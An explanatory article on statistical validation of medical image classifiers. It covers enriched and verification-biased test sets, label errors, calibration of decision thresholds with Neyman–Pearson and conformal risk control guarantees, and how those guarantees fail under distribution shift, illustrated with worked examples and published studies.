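
Recruiting 23,400 people to find 234 cancers is slow and expensive, so developers often take cancer cases from hospital archives. The resulting test set is enriched, meaning cancer is much more common in it than in routine practice. The FDA's 2022 guidance on software that helps doctors detect abnormalities says that a study in routine practice may be impractical when a disease is rare, and that an enriched collection is a possible substitute.

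Adding cancers to the test set does not bias the miss rate if they resemble those the classifier will be used to detect, but often they do not. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of large tumours and 12% of small ones. Its miss rate is 3% in an archive where 90% of the tumours are large, and 7% in a screening programme where half are small. Using a bigger archive with the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the 3%. If the team knows the mix of sizes in the programme, it can correct for the difference by weighting the two rates, but it can correct only for differences that have been recorded.

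Enrichment can also make a test too hard. FDA describes a "stress test", which deliberately includes more difficult cases than doctors usually see. Doctors may also read images differently when half of them show cancer, which matters if the test measures doctors and software together.

Invented cases resemble practice even less. Basu and colleagues compared their real messages with 41 scenarios written by doctors. Hazards made up 66% of the scenarios and 8% of the messages, and 20% of the scenarios used colloquial language, compared with 59% of the messages.

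Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues propose a compromise in which the study recruits ordinary patients from the start and also uses archived cases for an early check. Researchers can use that check to stop the study if the result is poor, but not to declare success, and they exclude the archived cases from the final analysis. In one of the hypothetical studies, sensitivity is 89% at the early check and 82% at the end, which suggests that the archived cases were easier.

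### Cancers that nobody looked for

The formulas assume that the team knows about every miss. In practice, patients whom the classifier flags usually get a biopsy or another reference test, but many of those it clears do not. The resulting distortion is called verification bias.

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 100 have cancer. The classifier flags 90 of those 100, so its true miss rate is 10%. Everyone it flags gets the reference test, but only a random 20% of the people it clears do.

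| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had reference test | 90 | 2,910 | 3,000 |
| Cleared, had reference test | 2 | 1,398 | 1,400 |
| Cleared, no reference test | 8 | 5,592 | 5,600 |

The study finds 92 cancers, two of which the classifier missed. Its apparent miss rate is 2 out of 92, or about 2%.

Because the 1,400 are a random fifth of the people cleared, the team can correct the estimate by multiplying the two missed cancers by five. That gives the right answer, 10 misses out of 100, but the estimate is very uncertain. At 95% confidence, two cancers in a one-fifth sample are compatible with as many as 29 among all 7,000 people cleared, a miss rate of 24%. The correction also fails if doctors chose whom to test. If they picked the patients who worried them most, the tested fifth would contain more than its share of the missed cancers, and multiplying by five would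 overstate the miss rate.

Unequal testing is common. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, a hospital study of a test for hidden blood in stool, 71% of patients with a positive result had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative result. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* reports the same problem in studies of thyroid lumps, where generally only patients who had surgery had a tissue diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies, of which only seven linked the records of women with negative results to a cancer registry.

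*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimate can depend on untested patients. In a tuberculosis survey in Lesotho, the estimated share of people with the disease ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers accounted for those with no confirmed result. The paper recommends testing everyone, or testing a random sample of the people cleared and weighting the results.

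### Wrong labels, related images and reused tests

Testing everyone does not help if the reference standard is wrong. Suppose 300 patients in a test set are labeled as having cancer, but six of them have only a harmless lesion that a pathologist misread. A perfect classifier finds no cancer in those six, so it appears to miss 2% of cancers and fails a 1% limit. Collecting 3,000 cases with the same share of wrong labels would give the same result. Testing a 1% limit therefore requires labels with an error rate well below 1%.

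Errors in the reference test can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is, if the classifier misses the same cases. A reference test can miss many cases. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a routine single-sputum test detected only 7 of 23 tuberculosis cases. *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories* points out that comparison with imperfect manual microscopy may make software look better or worse than it is. FDA asks manufacturers to account for uncertainty in the reference standard in their analysis, where applicable.

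Several images of one patient provide less evidence than the same number of images of different patients. Suppose a team runs the 59-case test on 60 cancer images, four from each of 15 patients, and the classifier always misses either all four of a patient's images or none. The test then has only 15 independent cases, so a classifier that misses 5% of patients would pass 46% of the time. Shafie and colleagues avoid this error by combining each woman's images into a single result before calculating the bound. One of their datasets has 337 images labelled positive but only 149 women with cancer. If the software missed none of them, counting images would give an upper bound of 0.9% on the miss rate, and counting women would give 2.0%.

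Shafie and colleagues calculated their bound from the pooled predictions of five separately trained copies of the model, so it does not describe any single model that a hospital could install.

A test set also becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to choose between models. Suppose a company tries ten versions on the same 59 cancers, each with a true miss rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 39%. The risk is greater if engineers study the missed cases and retrain the model to catch them, because the classifier may learn those images without improving on others. The company can correct for ten attempts as it would for ten categories, provided it planned them in advance. It is safer not to use the final test set until the model and threshold are fixed.

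### "You will never have enough images"

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) concludes that test sets provide little statistical basis for judging whether a vision system is safe. It starts from the failure rates that safety engineers work to, such as $10^{-8}$ per driving hour for road vehicles. Image tests cannot come close to verifying limits that low. By the exact bound, showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses takes 29,956 cases without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in 100 million takes about 300 million.

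Medical limits of 1–5% are much easier to test. A test of 59 positive cases for a 5% limit, or 299 for a 1% limit, is feasible for a common cancer, and DERM's later data included 1,889 melanomas. The engineering standard that Goldman and Tsotsos cite also has less demanding levels, at which equipment may fail once in 10 or once in 100 uses.

Their other objection concerns how people choose the images, and it does apply to medicine. In a random sample, the error in an estimate shrinks as the sample grows. In a sample that somebody has put together from whatever was available, it also depends on the correlation $\rho$ between whether an image enters the sample and whether the classifier gets it right:

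$$\text{mean squared error} \approx E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-n}{n} \times \sigma^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the population, $n$ is the number in the sample, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the classifier's correctness from image to image. Suppose there are 3,000 cancers, 300 of them are in the archive, and the true miss rate is 5%. A correlation of only 0.05 produces a typical error of 3.3 percentage points, enough to lower the measured miss rate to 1.7%. Nobody can detect the correlation from the sample alone.

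This is a strong argument against relying on archives, even for a 5% limit, but it is much weaker against a study of consecutive patients. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. A screening programme can use everyone who attends in the same way, provided it follows up the people the classifier clears.

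The concession covers only the hospital that supplied the cases, and a single hospital may not have enough of them. DERM pathways averaged 61 melanomas each, about a fifth of the number needed to show that a 1% limit is met.

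## Setting the decision threshold with a statistical guarantee

A binomial test checks a threshold that a team has already chosen. If the classifier fails, the team has to choose another threshold and test it on new cancer cases. Alternatively, the team can use labelled cases, called calibration cases, to choose the threshold by a rule that limits missed cancers however good or bad the model is.

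The highest threshold that misses no more than 5% of the calibration cancers can still miss more than 5% of cancers in general. The threshold is fitted to one sample of cancers, which is about as likely to be easier to detect than average as harder. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried a rule of this kind on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. In about half of them, the true rate of the more serious error was above the 5% limit. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

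### Neyman–Pearson classification

Neyman–Pearson classification minimises false alarms while keeping the miss rate at or below $\alpha$. It applies the approach Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used to design hypothesis tests, which was to cap the rate of the more serious error and then minimise the other.

Tong and colleagues give an algorithm that works with any model that produces a score:

1. Set aside half of the cancers and train the model on all the other cases.
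2. Score the $n$ cancers set aside and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each number of misses $x$, calculate $v(x)$, the probability that a classifier with a miss rate of exactly $\alpha$ would miss $x$ or fewer of the $n$ cancers. This is the same binomial sum as in the exact bound.

4. Find the largest $x$ for which $v(x)$ is at most $\delta$, the accepted risk of a bad threshold. Set the threshold at the $(x+1)$th lowest score, so that $x$ of the cancers fall below it.

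To see why this works, let $q$ be the score below which exactly 5% of future cancers fall. The threshold breaks a 5% limit only if it is above $q$. Since the threshold is the $(x+1)$th lowest score, this happens only if $x$ or fewer of the calibration cancers scored below $q$. Each calibration cancer has a 5% chance of scoring below $q$, so the probability of breaking the limit is $v(x)$.

The argument requires cancers that are independent, come from the same population as future patients, and were not used in training. With a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the minimum is again 59 cancers. With fewer, even the lowest cancer score is too high a threshold, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that no other score in the sample can then work. A hospital that follows the algorithm exactly needs 118 cancers, because the algorithm uses half of them for training.

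### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, provides a weaker guarantee from fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to limit the expected value of an error such as the miss rate. For missed cancers, their rule allows $x$ misses among $n$ calibration cancers if

$$\frac{x+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

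The extra one in the numerator counts the next patient as a miss in advance.

With 99 cancers and a 5% limit, the rule allows four misses, so the threshold is the fifth lowest score. The next patient with cancer brings the total to 100 and is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The classifier misses this patient only if their score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%.

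This reasoning assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The assumption holds for independent patients from one stable population, but it can fail if the hospital replaces its scanner after calibration.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result for losses that can take intermediate values, such as the fraction of a tumour that software leaves out. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that flags more as it increases, and let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the calibration cases. If no loss can exceed one, the rule picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

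$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The proof compares the real rule with a hypothetical one that also uses the next patient's loss. The hypothetical rule picks the least cautious setting that keeps the average of all $n+1$ losses at or below $\alpha$. Each of the $n+1$ patients is equally likely to be the last to arrive, so the last patient's expected loss at that setting is also at most $\alpha$. The real rule uses the largest possible value in place of the unknown loss, so its setting is at least as cautious. More caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss under the real rule is also at most $\alpha$.

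That last step fails for quantities that can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, such as the share of cleared patients who have cancer. Lowering the threshold removes people from the cleared group, and if those people are healthy, the share with cancer goes up. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. A team can fix the rule by replacing each loss with its worst value at any more cautious setting, but this works well only if the loss nearly always falls as caution increases.

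The researchers tried the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to leave out at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781 others and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average share of pixels left out was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of that spread comes from the test images, but the method limits only the average, so it does not prevent individual splits from exceeding 10%.

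### Limits that hold with high probability

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) describes a method that limits the miss rate of the particular threshold a hospital receives. The team starts with a threshold so low that the classifier flags everyone, then raises it in steps. At each step it calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate, and it stops just before the bound first exceeds the limit.

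Checking many thresholds would normally require a correction for multiple tests. This procedure needs none because the true miss rate can only rise with the threshold. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true miss rate is above the limit only if it accepts the first such threshold, which requires the confidence bound there to be wrong. The chance of that is at most $\delta$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes $\delta$ as the probability of drawing a bad calibration set.

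If each case is either missed or found, and the team uses the exact binomial bound, the threshold is the same as in Neyman–Pearson classification. The newer method can also handle partial losses, such as the fraction of a tumour left out.

A related method, Learn then Test, works even when the loss can rise as the setting becomes more cautious. It accepts a candidate setting only if a test on the calibration data rejects the hypothesis that the setting breaks the limit. The team can divide $\delta$ among the candidates, or test them in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first one that fails. With a fixed order, a mistake can occur only if the first bad setting in the list passes its test. Sesia and Svetnik use a fixed order to select low-risk cancer patients, because the share of selected patients who have an adverse event need not move in one direction as the threshold changes. They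 warn against calculating an ordinary confidence interval at every threshold and then picking the most generous threshold that passes, because this procedure gives no guarantee for the chosen threshold.

### Ninety-nine cancers and a 5% limit

The table shows the effect of allowing different numbers of misses among 99 calibration cancers. The figures come from the binomial formula, under the assumption that no two cancers have the same score.

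| Calibration cancers missed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 3% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 4% | 26% |
| 4 | 5% | 44% |

Conformal risk control allows four misses because it uses only the middle column, while the methods that require 95% confidence use the last column and allow one. The obvious rule of keeping the observed miss rate at or below 5% would also have allowed four, since four out of 99 is 4.04% and five is 5.05%. Conformal risk control often changes the threshold very little, and its main contribution is a proof of what the threshold achieves on average.

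Suppose 100 hospitals buy the same software and each calibrates it on 99 of its own cancer cases. If each hospital allows four misses, the average miss rate across the hospitals will be about 5%, but about 44 of them will have a rate above 5%. About five will miss 9% of cancers or more until they recalibrate. If each allows only one miss, about four hospitals will have a rate above 5%.

Luo and colleagues discuss a similar difference in driver warning systems. An average guarantee may satisfy individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision, but it is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, whose failures may occur together. A hospital is in a similar position to the company because, if its threshold is too high, every patient with cancer it sees faces the same excess risk.

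The stricter guarantee causes more false alarms. In the simulation by Tong and colleagues, the two groups' scores follow bell curves centred two standard deviations apart. A 5% miss rate then produces false alarms in 36% of healthy people, and a 2% miss rate produces them in 52%. A larger calibration set narrows the gap, because a team with more cancer cases can reach 95% confidence with a target miss rate closer to the limit.

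Conformal risk control is attractive for rare diseases because it can work with as few as 19 cancers at a 5% limit, but with 19 there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. A hospital that keeps one threshold for years should therefore require a high-probability guarantee, and send patients to a clinician if it has too few cases to obtain one. An average guarantee is easier to defend if the hospital recalibrates often on fresh cases, because good and bad calibration samples can then balance out.

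### Lung nodules and radiologists who disagree

In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) applied the average guarantee to software that finds lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on CT scans. They aimed for an average sensitivity of 90% per scan. Their main test counted nodules that measured at least 3 mm and that at least three of four radiologists had marked. They split 98 scans, containing 197 such nodules, evenly between calibration and testing. Over 10,000 random splits, the average sensitivity was 91.35%, with 2.25 false positives per scan. Individual radiologists generally have lower sensitivity but produce slightly fewer false positives.

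The researchers then changed how many radiologists had to agree.

| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Scans | Sensitivity at a fixed threshold of 0.5 | Sensitivity after calibration | False positives per scan after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 277 | 71.29% | 90.74% | 118.35 |
| At least 2 | 197 | 83.35% | 90.65% | 14.24 |
| At least 3 | 98 | 90.34% | 91.35% | 2.25 |
| All 4 | 83 | 90.60% | 91.43% | 2.75 |

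Calibration met the 90% target under every definition of a nodule. But when one radiologist's mark was enough to define one, the software had to report more than 100 false positives per scan, which would make it useless in practice. Its developers had trained it only on nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, so it gave many of the disputed nodules low scores. A guarantee of "90% sensitivity for nodules" therefore means little without the definition of a nodule.

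Two other choices affect the result. A nodule counts as detected if the software's box overlaps its true location by any amount, which suits a tool that only directs a radiologist's attention. Every scan also counts equally, however many nodules it contains. Hulsman and colleagues prefer this to pooling all the nodules, because a pooled figure can hide poor results in a few difficult scans. However, every scan contained at least one nodule, so the study did not measure false alarms in people without nodules.

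### Tumour volume and missed lesions

Segmentation software outlines a tumour instead of labelling the whole image, and its "miss rate" often means the share of the tumour's volume that it leaves out. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images*, set thresholds for five such models on six collections of scans. For each calibration scan, they found the highest threshold at which the model left out no more than a permitted share $\varepsilon$ of the lesion's voxels (three-dimensional pixels). They then chose a threshold low enough to meet this limit on about 80% of the calibration scans.

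On new scans, the models missed no more than the permitted share of the lesion about 80% of the time, compared with 30–63% at the usual threshold of 0.5. For kidney tumours, the models missed 49–58% of the lesion on average at the usual threshold. Calibration with a permitted share of 10% reduced this to 5–6%. The researchers also measured how much of each scan the models marked as lesion, but that measure does not distinguish tumour from healthy tissue marked by mistake.

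Tan and colleagues describe their guarantee as a limit on the expected miss rate that holds with high probability, but their theorem is weaker and limits only the chance that the model misses more than $\varepsilon$ of the next patient's lesion. With $\varepsilon$ at 10% and an accepted failure rate of 20%, the model could miss the entire lesion in one patient in five and 10% of it in the rest, an average of 28%, without contradicting the theorem. Limiting the average directly has a similar weakness. Luo and Zhou (2025) note in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* that some images can have very high miss rates while others have rates near zero.

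Zheng and Ray (2026), in *What Can Conformal Risk Control Certify for PET/CT Tumour Segmentation?*, compared limits on volume and on lesions. PET/CT scans combine a map of metabolic activity with a CT image, and one patient can have many separate tumours. The researchers used the output of an existing model, LesionTracer, for 900 cases to look for one threshold that would keep each kind of loss below 10% with 90% confidence.

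They found a threshold for missed tumour volume but not for missed lesions. Even at the lowest threshold they tried, the average missed-lesion loss was 17.7% among calibration cases that had lesions. This is because a threshold can only act on the scores the network produces. If the network scores a small tumour no higher than the healthy tissue around it, a threshold low enough to include the tumour also includes that tissue. At a threshold of zero, the software would miss nothing but would mark the whole body as tumour.

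Missed lesions have little effect on the volume figure because most of them are small. A lesion 7.5 mm across has one sixty-fourth of the volume of a similarly shaped one 30 mm across. In a patient with one of each, missing the small one leaves out 1.5% of the tumour volume but half of the lesions. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026) reports that the LesionTracer model missed 54.9% of lesions under 15 mm, yet the median error due to missed lesions was only 0.3% of tumour volume. A small lesion can still be very important, for example if it is the first sign that a cancer has spread.

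The successful limit on volume also depends on which patients are included in the average. Zheng and Ray obtained it by counting patients without lesions as having zero loss. If half of the patients had no lesions, an average loss of 10% overall would allow an average loss of 20% among patients with lesions. A limit meant to protect patients with cancer should be calibrated on those patients alone.

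### Calibrating each category

The guarantee still holds for patients with a particular finding when the threshold is calibrated only on such patients. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) proves this for conformal risk control. If all the patients are exchangeable, then those with melanoma, for example, are too, so the ordinary proof applies to them.

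Their experiments also show that a single threshold can leave too many errors undetected in one region. They built a program that directs a reviewer to the parts of an automatically drawn outline that are probably wrong, and allowed it to overlook 20% of the wrong pixels on average. Most wrong pixels lie close to the outline. With a single threshold, the program met the overall target but overlooked 31.8% of the wrong pixels further away on skin images and 36.4% on breast ultrasound. These errors include entire missed parts of a lesion, which a reviewer checking the outline is unlikely to notice. Separate thresholds for the two regions reduced these rates to 19.3% and 20.9%, but the reviewer had to inspect an extra 1.6% of the image area on skin images and 4.9% on ultrasound.

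Rare categories again have too few cases. Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, calibrated a detector separately for five types of bleeding in the head. They had 664 calibration examples of bleeding within the brain tissue but only 40 of epidural bleeding, which occurs between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. With a 5% limit on misses, 40 cases would be enough for a guarantee that holds on average, allowing one miss among them, but too few for one that holds with 95% confidence. The examples were image slices, several of which can come from one patient, so there were probably even fewer independent cases. The team also chose its final cut-offs by searching 441 combinations for the best performance on test data, which does not guarantee any miss limit.

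The chance of setting at least one bad threshold grows with the number of categories. A hospital can reject a fixed classifier that fails any one of five required tests, but calibration usually returns a threshold for every category, and any of them may be wrong. If each of five categories has 99 cancers and the team allows one miss in each, there is about an 18% chance that at least one true miss rate exceeds 5%. The Bonferroni correction would keep that chance below 5%, but it would allow no misses among the 99 cancers in each category.

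### Acting on some patients and deferring the rest

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, one method for deciding which patients the software should handle. It first uses labelled calibration cases to select patients for immediate action, such as assigning a diagnosis without further tests. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong decisions among the selected patients, to a chosen level such as 5%.

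StratCP defers everyone else and gives the clinician a list of possible diagnoses for each deferred patient. The lists should include the correct diagnosis for, say, 95% of these patients. Deferred patients tend to be harder cases, so lists calibrated on all patients would be too short. StratCP therefore calibrates them only on cases that the same rule would have deferred.

In a test with 39 possible eye conditions, StratCP acted on an average of 119.2 patients with an error rate of 4.8%, while standard conformal prediction acted on 97.5 with an error rate of 4.0%. Another test involved predicting whether a brain tumour had a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps to classify the tumour. In that test, 4.6% of StratCP's positive calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method, which exceeded the 5% limit.

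The 5% limit covers only the patients acted on, so it is not a miss rate, and neither is the limit on silenced heart alarms. A clinic that uses such a method to discharge patients and wants to limit missed cancers also has to calibrate the discharge decision on patients with cancer.

The false discovery rate is also an average over groups of patients, and a group in which the software acts on nobody counts as having no errors. Suppose software discharges nobody on 95 days out of 100, and on each of the other five days it discharges one patient, who has cancer. Averaged over days, its false discovery rate is 5%, although every patient it discharged had cancer. Sesia and Svetnik prove that the false discovery rate and the error rate among selected patients diverge only when selection is rare, so the problem mainly affects cautious software in small clinics.

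### Useless models with valid guarantees

None of these guarantees requires a good model. A program that gives every patient a random score could be calibrated on 99 cancers with one miss allowed. It would satisfy the 5% miss limit with 95% confidence, but it would be worthless because it would flag about 98% of healthy people. Similarly, a method that limits errors among the patients it acts on can satisfy its guarantee by deferring every patient.

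The calibration rule may also give no warning that something is wrong. When no setting satisfies the conformal risk control formula, the algorithm from Angelopoulos and colleagues returns the most cautious one. With 18 cancers and a 5% limit, it would flag every patient. *Beyond morphological dilation* (Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga, 2026) examines a similar problem in methods that expand a predicted outline until it is likely to contain the whole tumour. If the model has missed a separate tumour, the outline may have to grow too large to be useful to a clinician, even though the guarantee remains formally valid.

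A guarantee on the miss rate therefore doesn't show that a classifier is good. As with the classifier that flags everyone, the specification must also limit false alarms and deferrals, which a hospital can measure fairly easily. Healthy patients are plentiful, and if the team sets the threshold using only cancer cases, it can use separate healthy cases for an ordinary test of specificity, which the random program would immediately fail. With 1,000 healthy cases, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true value.

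Learn then Test can include limits on both the miss rate and the false alarm rate in the calibration. Hulsman and colleagues mention earlier work that did this for a medical image classifier. A team might require at most 5% misses and at least 40% specificity, and accept only thresholds that pass both tests. If none does, the method returns no threshold, and the team knows it needs more cases or a better model.

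## When patients, scanners or prevalence change

When a threshold is calibrated on last year's cancers, its guarantee holds only if new cancers are like those, a condition called exchangeability. A hospital can break this condition without changing the software, for example by buying a new scanner, opening a clinic in another district or adopting a new diagnostic guideline. The classifier will still produce plausible scores, and nobody will be able to tell from the scores alone that the guarantee no longer holds.

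### Which error rates move

A hypothetical hospital screens 10,000 people a year, 100 of whom have cancer. Its classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a specificity of 70%. The table shows the effect of four changes, each on its own.

| Change | Miss rate | Specificity | NPV | Missed cancers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 70% | 99.93% | 5 |
| A new scanner lowers every score | 10% | 81% | 99.88% | 10 |
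| Early tumours rise from 50% to 80% of cancers | 6.8% | 70% | 99.90% | 6.8 |
| Prevalence rises from 1% to 3% | 5% | 70% | 99.78% | 15 |
| Pathologists count 20 more lesions as cancer | 12.5% | 70% | 99.78% | 15 |

The scanner row assumes that the scores of healthy and diseased people follow bell curves of equal width, and that the new images lower every score by a little over a third of a standard deviation. More cancers fall below the threshold and are missed, but staff would notice fewer false alarms and might think the new scanner was an improvement. A scanner that raised every score would have the opposite effect. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) describes a real shift in the dangerous direction, in which a change in how images were acquired brought in malignant lesions that looked benign.

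In the severity row, the classifier misses 2% of advanced tumours and 8% of early ones. Specificity stays the same because the healthy people have not changed. A different mix of harmless conditions would change specificity instead.

A change in prevalence alone changes neither rate, so the guarantee still holds for a threshold calibrated only on cancers. But a campaign that brings in more people with cancer may well bring in earlier cancers too, in which case two rows of the table apply at once.

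In the last row, the classifier's output for each patient is unchanged, but the pathologists now count 20 borderline lesions as cancer, including 10 that the classifier had cleared. NPV stays above 99.7% in every row, so a hospital that monitored only NPV could easily overlook a doubled miss rate.

Statisticians sort such changes into three types. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines them for clinical software. In covariate shift, the inputs change but a given input still has the same probability of disease. In label shift, the prevalence changes but diseased and healthy cases each look as they did before. In concept drift, the relationship between input and label changes while the inputs stay the same.

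Real changes often fit none of these definitions. In the example, a score of 0.3 indicates a higher probability of cancer on the new scanner than on the old one, so the change is not covariate shift, though people tend to describe a new scanner that way. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic, in which a disease can become more common while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms. It argues that the useful distinction is between harmful and harmless shifts, because a model may still work well after a large change in its inputs.

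### Certificates that failed at another site

Two studies from 2026 took thresholds whose guarantee held on one set of images and applied them to another set. Both concern segmentation, so their error rates are shares of missed pixels or voxels. The studies can show whether a guarantee transfers, but not how many diagnoses a hospital would miss.

*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tested software that outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs. The photographs came from three public databases and were taken with three cameras in three populations. Conformal risk control set the software's threshold so that it would miss at most 15% of vessel pixels on average. When the researchers applied a threshold set on one database to a harder one, the software missed 27%. The certified limit was still 15%, and only someone with labelled images from the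 new site could have discovered the discrepancy.

In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) took a network trained on a CT collection called AMOS and used up to 236 AMOS scans to set a separate threshold for each of 12 organs. Each threshold was meant to miss at most 10% of the organ's voxels on average, with 90% confidence. The thresholds worked on held-out AMOS scans. The team then applied them unchanged to 163 scans from RAOS, a collection that includes many patients who have had organs partly or wholly removed.

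The last column of the table gives the approximate number of labelled RAOS scans needed to restore the guarantee with a useful threshold, calculated with the more efficient of two statistical bounds.

| Organ | Voxels missed, AMOS | Voxels missed, RAOS | Local scans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 6.1% | 8.5% | 25 |
| Liver | 6.3% | 8.5% | 25 |
| Bladder | 6.1% | 8.8% | 25 |
| Spleen | 6.4% | 10.5% | 25 |
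| Left kidney | 6.4% | 13.0% | 25 |
| Right kidney | 6.4% | 14.3% | 25 |
| Oesophagus | 6.4% | 15.2% | 80 |
| Pancreas | 6.3% | 15.2% | 40 |
| Gallbladder | 6.3% | 16.1% | More than 100 |
| Duodenum | 6.3% | 29.7% | More than 100 |
| Both adrenal glands | 0% | 0% | More than 100 |

Seven of the 12 organs exceeded the limit. The two adrenal glands stayed within it only because their threshold was zero, which makes the software mark the whole scan as adrenal gland. The other three organs met the limit with a meaningful threshold.

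The average share of missed voxels was nearly the same in patients with no organs removed (11.1%) as in those with whole organs removed (12.2%), so surgery probably does not explain the failure. The data did not include scanner and protocol details, so the researchers could not identify the cause. A hospital in the same position would know that its guarantee had failed but not what to fix.

A smaller calibration set made the thresholds look more transferable. With 59 AMOS scans instead of the full set, typically only two organs exceeded the 10% limit on RAOS. The greater uncertainty had lowered the thresholds, so the software marked more tissue and missed less. When the team tightened the limit to 5%, typically no organ exceeded it, but eight of the 12 thresholds were so low that the software marked everything. A report that a guarantee still held in a new setting therefore needs to include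 the false alarms.

### The patients whom lung cancer triage released

The third study is closer to the question of missed patients, although its outcome is death rather than a missed diagnosis. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined models that predict whether someone with non-small-cell lung cancer will die within 24 months. The software releases patients it classifies as low-risk and sends everyone else to a clinician. The models were trained on data from 420 patients, of whom 59.8% died within that time. Li and colleagues applied them to 123 patients from another collection, of whom 28 (22.8%) died.

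They divided the 123 patients at random into three groups. They used 31 patients to correct the scores for the lower death rate, shifting them all until the average matched the death rate in that group. They used another 31 to set the release threshold so that the software's list of possible outcomes would include the true one for 90% of patients. They then evaluated the results on the remaining 61 and repeated the procedure 200 times. The table shows the average results for the model based on clinical data.

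| Method | Patients sent to a clinician | Patients who died, released without review |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, uncorrected scores | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| A separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction released 39% of the patients who went on to die, although it seemed to save more than half of the clinicians' work. The software's lists still included the true outcome for 91.0% of patients, down from 91.7%.

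The 90% guarantee held throughout, but like a pooled limit on missed cancers, it allows errors to be concentrated in one group. It permits 10 of every 100 lists to omit the true outcome, and all 10 may belong to patients who die. If 59.8% of patients die, the lists must still include the true outcome for at least 83% of those deaths, but this minimum drops to 56% if 22.8% die. A lower death rate can therefore weaken the protection for patients who die even when a hospital recalibrates on its own cases, unless it calibrates on those patients separately.

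Separate calibration needs at least nine deaths for a 90% guarantee, but a group of 31 patients averaged about seven. In 77% of the random divisions, the group had too few deaths, so the software could not release anyone. Li and colleagues calculate that about 55 calibration patients would give a 90% chance of having enough. More data only partly solved the problem, because with 61 calibration patients the software still sent 85% of patients to a clinician. The model was also weak, with an AUC of 0.69.

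The exact percentages should not be applied to other hospitals. The study left out 88 of the collection's 211 patients because their data or follow-up were incomplete. The correction also made almost no difference with a second model, based on features of the scans. With or without it, the software released about 41% of the patients who died.

### Reweighting the old cases

Weighting can correct for an archive with too many large tumours, and it can likewise adapt old calibration cases to a hospital's new patients. The weight of a case with features $x$ is

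$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

or how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were. Suppose the classifier missed 4 of 160 large tumours and 6 of 40 small ones, for a miss rate of 5%. If half of the tumours at the new hospital are small, each small tumour gets a weight of 2.5 and each large one 0.625. The weighted miss rate is 17.5 out of 200, or 8.75%. The estimate is also less certain than before, because the unequal weights leave the 200 cases with about as much information as 128 equally weighted ones.

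The method assumes that only tumour size has changed, or at least that tumours of a given size are as easy to detect as before. It also requires every kind of new case to appear in the calibration set, because weighting cannot make up for a missing kind of tumour. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends Learn then Test to this setting, but still relies on these assumptions about the shift.

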